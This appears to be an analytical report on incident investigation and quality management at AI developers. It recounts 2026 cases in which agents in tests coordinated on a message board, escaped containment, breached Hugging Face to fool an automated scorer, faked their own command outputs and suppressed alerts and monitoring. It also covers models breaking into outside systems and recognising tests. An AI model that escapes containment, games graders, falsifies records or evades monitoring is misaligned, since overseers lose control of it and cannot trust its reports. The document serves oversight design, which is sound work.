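OpenAI also looked for causes in the agents' behaviour. The test included 198 exercises that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Its agent monitoring could have caught this earlier, but OpenAI had focused it more on employees' use of models for coding than on research runs.

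### Five whys, fault trees and systems analysis

The simplest technique for finding a root cause is the five whys, which Toyota made famous. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why of each answer until reaching something the organisation can change. For example, why did the ExploitGym run continue after 27 June? On-call staff advised that it could. Why did they think so? They may have had no rule about agents that coordinate. Why was there no rule? Perhaps nobody had expected agents to coordinate.

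Only the first of these answers is on record, and an investigator can easily slip from evidence into plausible guesses. The technique also follows only one chain of causes. An investigator who began by asking why the agents tried to escape would have found the impossible exercises but never got to the on-call staff.

A fault tree allows for several causes at once. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from the harm and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it. For this breach, agents had to try to escape, containment had to fail, and people had to fail to stop the agents in time. People could fail because no alert sounded, because the alert reached nobody with authority to stop the test, or because someone with that authority let it continue. If these three failures were independent and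 had invented chances of 10%, 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 35%. The response can therefore be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable.

However, a fault tree contains only the causes its analyst thought of. Before May 2026, few analysts would have included agents leaving each other messages on a software server. The probabilities assigned to human decisions are also mostly guesswork.

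Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system. The investigator draws a diagram of who controls what, from the software that confines the agents to the executives who set the rules, then asks what each person in it was responsible for, what information reached them, and why their decision seemed reasonable to them. At OpenAI, this would lead fairly directly to the fact that leaders didn't know in July about the message board the team had seen in May.

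Leveson's method is probably the best of the three for AI companies, but it is slow and has no obvious stopping point. It doesn't produce a probability, and two analysts may draw the diagram differently. It requires access to both managers and logs, which outside investigators may not get.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate misbehaviour by AI agents. It covers the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share what they find. In a full investigation, researchers would ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that, for especially thorough work, METR suggests removing parts of the training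 data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This would be expensive, but it would let investigators rerun events with one thing changed, which plane crash investigators cannot do.

The next day METR and Redwood Research agreed to a narrower investigation with OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, but they took no payment.

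They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to the exercises online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. This difference affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

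The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded METR's questions about training, wider patterns and worse behaviour, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they were free to describe the scope of their work and indicate whether important material was missing.

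The investigators also couldn't fully trust the evidence, because in at least 96 of the records, agents had faked the results of some of their own commands. The investigators found only small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs, but anyone building a timeline would want to know which ones are reliable.

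There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair, and the investigators were open about its limits. For a root-cause analysis, though, the narrow scope was a bigger problem than the short time, because even with more time, the same questions would not have covered the on-call staff's decision of 27 June.

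OpenAI's own report had gaps too. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company hadn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents, but Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified vulnerability.

### Which causes are documented?

The causes below are either documented, meaning that OpenAI or the outside investigators reported them, or inferred from the timeline or from the fixes OpenAI later chose.

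| Kind | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Many exercises were probably impossible, and agents had a long time to attempt them | Documented by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues |
| Technical | Agents that should have been isolated shared a server | Documented by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues |
| Technical | Training had rewarded similar behaviour | Documented by OpenAI only |
| Procedural | Agent monitoring concentrated on coding and less on research runs | Documented by OpenAI |
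| Procedural | On-call staff had no clear rule for when to stop a run | Inferred from OpenAI's plan to write such rules |
| Procedural | Tests resumed before anyone understood why agents had attacked the server | Inferred from the two-day gap |
| Organisational | Leaders didn't know what other staff had seen | Documented by OpenAI |
| Organisational | It was unclear who could decide to pause a test | Inferred from OpenAI's plan to clarify this |
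| Organisational | The company put speed ahead of safety | Alleged by California's attorney general, not proven |

The evidence is strongest for the technical causes. OpenAI wrote in August that its report focused on technical lessons and that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Outsiders have to guess at most of the organisational causes until they can see the results of such a review.

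### California's claim about culture

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the breach "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and of stonewalling the state's investigation (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

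Bonta described the breach as one of 80 known incidents, in a statement carried by Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The number comes from OpenAI, which allegedly told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants financial penalties and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

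In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also points to the detailed reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents.

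The reply is partly convincing. Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models, so a culture peculiar to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. But competing companies could all be under the same pressure to move fast. The 80 incidents would be useful evidence if investigators could compare them. If staff had often seen a warning and carried on, the cause would look organisational. Unrelated configuration errors would be weaker support for the state's claim.

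"Culture" is also a poor final answer in a root-cause analysis, because nobody can repair it directly. The company needs to know which incentives, rules or decisions to change. The allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up is more useful, because investigators could check it through interviews and internal messages. If true, it might help explain why warnings didn't reach the right people.

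### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

In three incidents, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems through an internet connection that nobody knew was open. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. That month, it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. In keeping with what it called a blameless postmortem culture, the company said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A blameless postmortem tries to learn why people acted as they did without punishing them, so that they have less reason to hide mistakes.

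By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January. Its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of records that the company came across in August while assembling material to share with METR. The outside review therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had finished its work. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

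Anthropic also revised its explanation of the causes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* cites a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In July, Anthropic had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company acknowledged in its September assessment that this was a mistake, and drew on repeated runs and measurements of activity inside the models.

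A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the revised diagnosis. In August the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the testers had given it access deliberately, so an accidental connection could not explain what it did. If Anthropic had only closed the open connection, at least one cause would have remained.

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in test environments built by the same contractor, Irregular, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic attributed the first three to a misunderstanding between the two companies. An Irregular spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company appreciated Anthropic's transparency and looked forward to working together on security. Both companies said they were still investigating.

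Some reports have blamed misconfigurations by the contractor Irregular for incidents at several AI companies. The companies' own statements clearly support this for Anthropic, but according to OpenAI's report, the Hugging Face breach happened in an environment that OpenAI ran. Meta's models have also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but that alone doesn't show that Irregular was involved.

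### Strong and weak repairs

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis for decades, but critics complain that it often leads to weak fixes. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) raises this among other objections. An investigation might take weeks and then recommend only more training or a reminder to follow the policy. Suppose a nurse mistakes concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, for a harmless solution and injects it. The hospital could tell nurses to read labels more carefully, or it could remove the concentrated drug from the ward. The reminder is much cheaper, but it will probably fail the next time a nurse is tired.

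Defenders of root cause analysis blame its shortcomings on the way hospitals use it. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) proposed ranking fixes by strength and measuring whether they work. Strong fixes make the wrong action difficult or impossible, while weak ones depend on people remembering to act correctly. The report puts double checks in the weak group, along with training and warnings. By this ranking, having a second person review the work is a weak way to make AI safer. A second reader can skim a report, but it is much harder to ignore software that blocks the release of a model's weights until two people approve.

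Several of OpenAI's fixes are strong by this measure. In August it paused some of its research and kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By November it was training its frontier models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model also has to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that it has also built a central control that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of a command.

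One of the less technical changes is the most relevant to the decision of 27 June. Under the plan in OpenAI's August report, the most severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses what was apparently the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop. People still have to follow the rule, so deadline pressure could weaken it, but a nervous employee can cite it to justify a pause.

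OpenAI tested its new agent monitoring by replaying records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but this was not a hard test because the designers already knew what the system had to catch.

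An incident on 20 September provides better evidence. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, whereas in July it had resumed testing after two. Detection and response had clearly improved. But a model had again got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet, so the repairs to containment had not yet removed the cause.

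Failures may also go undetected. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape their test environments, which should reveal some weaknesses before they lead to an accident, but it designs and grades these tests itself.

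## Do quality management systems improve results, and is AI different?

It is hard to show that setting objectives, looking for failures and removing their causes improves a company's results, though it should. This is hard even in auditing, where regulators have counted mistakes for years.

### Deficient audits

Every year PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of completed audits and count those with a serious deficiency, meaning that the audit firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The Center for Audit Quality, a trade body for auditors, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that the client's accounts may still be correct.

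The American figures below come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Those for the latest year come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The last column shows a similar measure from *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), in which IFIAR, an international forum of audit regulators, pooled results from 52 jurisdictions.

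| Year | All firms the PCAOB inspected | Big Four in the United States | Six largest networks worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% | – |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% | 30% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% | 32% |
| 2024 | 39% (estimate) | 20% | 34% |
| 2025 | – | 8% | 35% |

The Big Four's rate fell by more than two-thirds in two years. QC 1000 had not taken effect when the firms did these audits, but the global networks they belong to began yearly evaluations of their quality management in 2023, which may have helped. PCAOB staff suggested other reasons for the improvement in 2024: audit teams spent more of the week working together in person, inexperienced staff got more training, and supervisors reviewed work more closely. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A good quality management system might have led the firms to make these changes, or they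 might have made them anyway as the pandemic receded.

The inspectors also affect the rate. They pick audits largely by risk, and their view of what is risky changes. In 2024, for example, they paid particular attention to regional banks and merging companies. They may also have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. The post acknowledges that a softer regulator is speculation, because the inspection process is confidential, but finds it even harder to believe that all four firms suddenly improved at once.

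Worldwide, the rate for the six largest networks fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% as most countries moved to ISQM 1. This rise weakens the case that quality management caused the American improvement. It doesn't show that ISQM 1 made audits worse, and IFIAR cautions that its survey doesn't measure changes in audit quality. The systems themselves often have flaws. In the survey, regulators reported deficiencies in monitoring and remediation at 32% of the firms whose systems they inspected.

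To isolate the effect of a quality management system, researchers would need to compare firms that have one with similar firms that don't but face the same inspectors. Regulators usually require every firm to adopt a standard on the same date, which leaves no comparison group.

### Firms that adopted ISO 9001

Companies can choose whether to adopt ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, so researchers can compare those that did with those that didn't. But the two groups may have differed before adoption, a problem called a selection effect.

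Suppose that ISO 9001 were useless. Of 100 well-run companies, 80 adopt it, and 5% go out of business whether they adopt it or not. Of 100 badly run companies, 20 adopt it, and 20% go out of business either way. On average, 8 of the 100 adopters would fail, compared with 17 of the 100 others, so the certificate would appear to have roughly halved the failure rate.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) tried to deal with this by matching 471 Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with 471 that didn't but that they estimated had been about as likely to, given their characteristics. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries didn't.

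Researchers can match companies only on characteristics they can measure, and they can rarely tell from company data how careful the managers are. Some differences between the groups remained after matching, according to Levine and Toffel's online appendix. A company may also have sought the certificate because a big customer demanded it, and that customer's orders could then explain why the company survived.

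This is still better evidence than the audit figures because it has a comparison group, and it suggests that quality management does some good. But it mostly concerns business success. The benefit for injuries, the outcome closest to safety, was small.

### Adoption on paper only

A company can also get the certificate and carry on much as before. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed companies in China certified to standards in the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001, for *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (2006). They found that companies chose how seriously to follow the standard based on what their customers wanted, how closely customers checked, and whether the company expected customers to penalise it for lapses.

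An average across all certified companies therefore combines those that changed how they work with those that mainly changed their paperwork. It probably understates how much a system can improve results when people use it, and it leads outsiders to trust any particular certificate too much.

Audit firms, too, can leave known problems unfixed. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential if the firm resolves them within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB published previously confidential parts of two earlier reports because it wasn't satisfied with the fixes.

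The pressure that Christmann and Taylor describe would probably be weaker at an AI company, because customers notice when a model is slow or gives bad answers but would rarely know that someone had skipped a safety check. A board that wants to know whether its company follows its own system in practice should ask to see deficiencies that reviewers found and the tests showing that the fixes worked.

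### No agreed measure of a safe model

Even a sincere AI developer faces problems that a manufacturer or audit firm doesn't. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists 39 unresolved problems in applying the established stages of risk management to frontier AI. It classes 19 of these as conflicts with the established approach or challenges to it. The rest reflect a lack of scientific consensus or poor implementation.

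Several of the conflicts concern what counts as safe. Safety engineers usually combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a threshold identifies possible harms but doesn't measure how likely anyone is to cause them.

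Many developers also look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies choose different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' models. If a company allowed each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, eight releases in a row could pass while the risk more than doubled.

### Models that can recognise tests

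Unlike an invoice under audit, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen created a similar problem by programming diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had to program this behaviour deliberately, but a model could learn it without anyone intending it.

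Ziosi and colleagues warn that growing capabilities can make tests less accurate, particularly when models act as agents. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results. This complicates monitoring because a reviewer who reruns a test may get the same wrong answer.

The remedy that worked for cars was to compare their behaviour in tests with their behaviour in ordinary use. A developer could use its logs to make the same comparison for its models, at least for things they do often. But it would learn little about a model that misbehaves only in a rare situation that hasn't come up yet.

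### Disasters that haven't happened

Hospitals and airlines can learn from thousands of past accidents, but some AI risks, such as a permanent loss of human control, have no relevant history. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues note that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Many safeguards are also too new to have a track record.

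A long period without a disaster is limited evidence of safety. If a company's chance of catastrophe were the same every year, ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual chances above about 26%, which is far too high to accept. That assumption may not hold either, because the company will have changed its models many times in those ten years.

Near misses are more informative. Investigators could study the break-ins of 2026 as real containment failures. But nobody knows how many such break-ins to expect for every catastrophe, so it is hard to estimate risk from them.

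Safety cases, which OpenAI has begun to use, can bring together whatever evidence exists. Ziosi and colleagues question whether they suit frontier AI, because engineers developed them for mature technical systems and they can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. A reviewer can check whether each test in a safety case was done properly, but will find it much harder to notice that the case omits a danger.

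### Methods that change within months

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went through five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. The PCAOB, by comparison, is taking more than two years to bring QC 1000 into force. If an AI developer took that long to introduce its rules, the tests they described might no longer be in use when the rules took effect.

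Frequent changes also make it hard to compare one year with the next. If a company replaces an easy hacking test with a harder one, its new model may score lower than the old one did even though the new one is more dangerous.

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should treat safety commitments somewhat like software, publishing a rough version early and improving it as they notice problems, rather than waiting for mature methods. He says a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, partly because the most worrying systems don't exist yet, and he finds it unrealistic either to delay AI for that long or to leave it unrestricted in the meantime. He suggests that critics pay less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it, and whether the company lists open questions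 and eventually resolves them.

This is a strong argument against waiting for the kind of risk assessment that nuclear plants have, but a much weaker one against the auditors' cycle, because monitoring and correction are themselves a way of revising. A company that revises its framework without monitoring has to rely on anecdotes and the loudest complaints. Monitoring would show which rule failed, how often and why. Even Karnofsky's own test, whether a company resolves its open questions, requires someone to keep a list of them and check it.

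A company might also revise its framework for its own convenience. Anthropic (2026) said version 3.0 would build on what had worked, fix shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic reasoned that blindly following this principle wouldn't make the world safer if competitors pressed on. Karnofsky, who had argued for the changes, expected moving away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

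Both sides could accept that a list of versions doesn't show whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because it found a promise inconvenient. The company could make this easier to judge by recording the evidence behind each change, who approved it, and whether the new rule is stricter or looser.

### Deming's point about inspection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan after the Second World War, told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* applies this advice to AI. Inspectors can find defects only after the process has produced them. If a factory makes 1,000 faulty parts and its inspectors catch 95%, it still ships 50. Doubling its output without changing anything else would raise that number to 100.

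A quality management system can meet this objection if the company traces defects to their causes and changes how it makes things, but the company has to know what to change. The strongest remedy is to remove the danger, as a hospital does when it takes a concentrated drug off the ward. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be filtering dangerous material out of the training data. According to Ziosi and colleagues, early evidence suggests that filtering can leave a model without complex scientific knowledge but may not remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, though attackers can often restore it.

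This limits what root-cause analysis can achieve. A developer that traces a break-in partly to the model's willingness to do harm, as Anthropic did, can retrain the model, but it can't yet be sure the problem is gone. It then has to rely on tests and containment, which is close to the dependence on inspection that Deming warned about.

### Which parts of the cycle transfer?

The later steps of quality management transfer best to AI. Reviewers can follow up findings, investigate root causes and retest repairs without agreeing on what makes a model safe, because much of this work concerns what people and software did. Changes in test methods are also less of a problem for these steps. If a developer replaced its hacking test every quarter, a reviewer could still check whether someone ran the current version before release. The main exception is a repair to a model's behaviour, which is hard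 to verify if the model can recognise the test.

Quality objectives transfer in part. A developer can set objectives about its own conduct as precisely as an audit firm does, but an objective that a model be safe enough requires a measure of safety that doesn't exist yet. Risk assessment transfers least well, because ranking risks by likelihood may be little more than guesswork when nobody can estimate how likely a disaster is.

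The chief executive's yearly conclusion could therefore cover only whether staff followed the safety procedures and whether fixes to those procedures worked.

The case for adopting the cycle rests more on reasoning than on measured results. But the steps that transfer best to AI address failures that AI companies have had, such as the lost warnings at OpenAI and the unchecked internet connection at Anthropic, and a developer can fix problems like these without a theory of safe AI.

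## What does internal separation of duties require?

The reviewers who found 12 untested checkpoints at the invented company had neither trained the models nor built the approval software. If the software's designers had done the review, they would probably have tested the case they designed it for, a new model arriving on a cluster, and found that the software worked. For this reason, auditors and security engineers have spent decades working out which jobs to separate and what else an organisation needs for the separation to work.

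### Where the principle comes from

Accountants treat separation of duties as one of the ordinary controls that managers build into a process. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), a guide from a committee of five American accounting and finance bodies, includes it alongside approvals and reconciliations. GAO groups the duties to be separated into authority, custody and accounting. At an AI developer, the equivalents might be approving a model's use, controlling the computers that hold its weights, and keeping the test records.

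Computer security researchers took up the idea in the 1980s, when most of their work served the military, which mainly wanted to keep secrets. David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses care more about stopping people from altering data improperly. They proposed that users should be able to change important data only through approved programs, and that a company should divide each operation among several people. To buy something, for example, one employee authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. An employee would then need help from colleagues to pay for goods that never arrived. Their most basic rule is that whoever writes or certifies one of the approved programs may not run it on real data. They also suggested picking the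 people for some operations at random, so that would-be conspirators can't count on working together.

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes separation of duties as control AC-5. It requires an organisation to document which duties it separates and to set people's computer permissions to match. Permissions matter because an engineer's access to the training cluster and to the approval software may each look harmless, but together let the engineer approve their own model. NIST also advises that staff who administer access should not administer audit functions, because the same person could otherwise grant improper access to the model weights and delete the record of it.

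ISQM 1 applies the principle to judgement by barring anyone who worked on an audit from later inspecting it. The ban also covers the quality reviewer, an experienced auditor who checks the team's main conclusions before the firm signs its opinion. The reviewer did none of the original work but accepted it, and so would be inspecting their own decision. A companion standard, ISQM 2, requires a partner who led a client's audit to wait at least two years before becoming the quality reviewer for that client.

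### Which duties should an AI developer keep apart?

The table applies these rules to the main duties in a developer's safety work.

| Duty | Keep apart from | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | All the others | The team has spent months on the model and wants to see it released |
| Setting its risk thresholds | Training, approving use, auditing | Someone keen to launch could raise a limit after seeing the score |
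| Testing it | Training, approving use, investigating, auditing | A tester who also decides on the launch may read a borderline result generously |
| Running agent monitoring | Training, approving use, investigating, auditing | Staff could mute alerts about their own runs or explain away an alert they missed |
| Approving its use | All the others | The approver could ask for an easier test or defend a bad approval afterwards |
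| Investigating incidents | Training, testing, agent monitoring, approving use, auditing | Investigators might have to conclude that their own decision caused the failure |
| Auditing the whole | All the others | Auditors would be assessing controls they run themselves |

Builders will still test their own model throughout training, and they should. The table covers the tests the company relies on when deciding whether to use the model.

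The same people may do both duties in only four of the 21 possible pairs. Those who set thresholds may also test, run agent monitoring or investigate, and testers may also run agent monitoring. Most of this work is a check on the builders, and a biologist who knows which abilities would be dangerous may well be the best person to write the test for those abilities. The company should record the threshold before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. If one group sets thresholds, tests and runs agent monitoring, the company needs five groups for the seven duties.

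AI agents complicate separation of duties because they now do much of the work at AI companies. Under a related principle that NIST applies, users and software acting on their behalf should have only the access their tasks require. By the same logic, an agent that writes the approval software should not have the credentials to install it. An engineer who directs one agent to write code and another to review it hasn't separated those duties, because one person still controls both.

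### The three lines model

Many companies divide risk management duties according to the three lines model. The first line is the product teams, who manage the risks their product creates. Specialists in risk, security or compliance form the second line, which helps and challenges the product teams. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. The second line is still part of management, so its head may answer to the same chief executive as the product teams.

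*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use the three lines of defense model. Research leads and product managers would be responsible for the risks of their own projects, and the executives above them would have ultimate responsibility. Safety researchers are harder to place. If they build a classifier that blocks harmful answers, they are building part of the product, so someone else should test it, even if the builders are on a safety team.

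The model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% at financial institutions. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. One study of multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, although passing an audit may have made managers feel safer without reducing the risk.

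Critics of the model say risk specialists often lack the expertise to challenge the product teams, grow too close to them, and see only what those teams choose to show. They also worry that when several groups share responsibility for a risk, each may assume another is handling it. Schuett accepts these shortcomings but doesn't think they discredit the model, and suggests that how a company implements it probably matters most. That seems right, but it also makes the model hard to prove wrong, since its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

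### Schuett's case for internal audit

Most board directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal audit could correct this. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate.

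Internal auditors might find, for example, that the company never tests for some dangerous ability, that its laboratory results are a poor guide to real use, or that the people who built a model also ran its tests and played down worrying results. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. Several frameworks have included promises to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors who attend meetings, interview staff and read documents could find out whether anyone seriously considered that they might not be.

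Schuett also proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may be reluctant to send secrets outside the company or to confront a research lead who is threatening to fire them. Internal auditors could take the matter to the board, though Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical role for them.

At the time, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, judging by public information. Schuett concedes that setting one up would have drawbacks. Audits annoy busy people and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers can also capture internal audit through informal influence, even if it officially reports to the board. The benefits also depend on auditors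 who can recognise a bad safety test, but few candidates know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

Schuett concludes that these limits don't outweigh the benefits. This is persuasive for a company whose decisions are as consequential as a frontier developer's, but the risk of capture deserves more weight than it gets in a list of drawbacks. A captured auditor can be worse than no auditor because the board will believe the auditor's reports.

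### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long faced a similar problem with the statistical models they use to estimate, for example, which borrowers will default. A flawed model can lose a bank a great deal of money. American supervisors therefore encourage "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are expert and objective enough to find a model's weaknesses and influential enough to get them fixed.

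The current version is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April. It replaced the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, and several related documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that they are novel and changing quickly. It is not enforceable, but supervisors can still act against a bank whose poor handling of models is unsafe or illegal. Neither version was meant for AI developers, who can only borrow the ideas.

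In the 2011 text, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 text's criteria of expertise, independence and organisational standing are much the same, but the Federal Reserve now judges the quality of validation, the process of checking a model, on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 text already treated independence as a means to an end, but it sets out more fully what independence requires, so it remains more useful for designing a checking function.

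Under the 2026 guidance, banks' internal auditors generally assess whether validation is rigorous without repeating it. Schuett would give auditors at AI companies a broader role, including challenging biased readings of test results and perhaps testing models for deception. Auditors who did this regularly would end up auditing their own work, so the banks' division of labour seems better.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned against relying on a model's users to find its faults, because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. At an AI company, a product manager will complain about a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests long before complaining about one that lets too many harmful requests through.

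Separate validation has not always protected banks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in London. Its own task force reported in 2013 that the bank's new model for measuring the risk of these trades contained a spreadsheet error that made them look less risky. A separate review group had approved the model. The traders' side had pressed for quick approval, and the task force thought this might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws.

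### What makes a checker independent in practice?

A separate testing team is not necessarily independent. To make it so, a company should start by having the team report to an executive who isn't responsible for the launch. The board should also appoint and remove the head of internal audit, because reporting to the board gives that person little independence if the chief executive can dismiss them.

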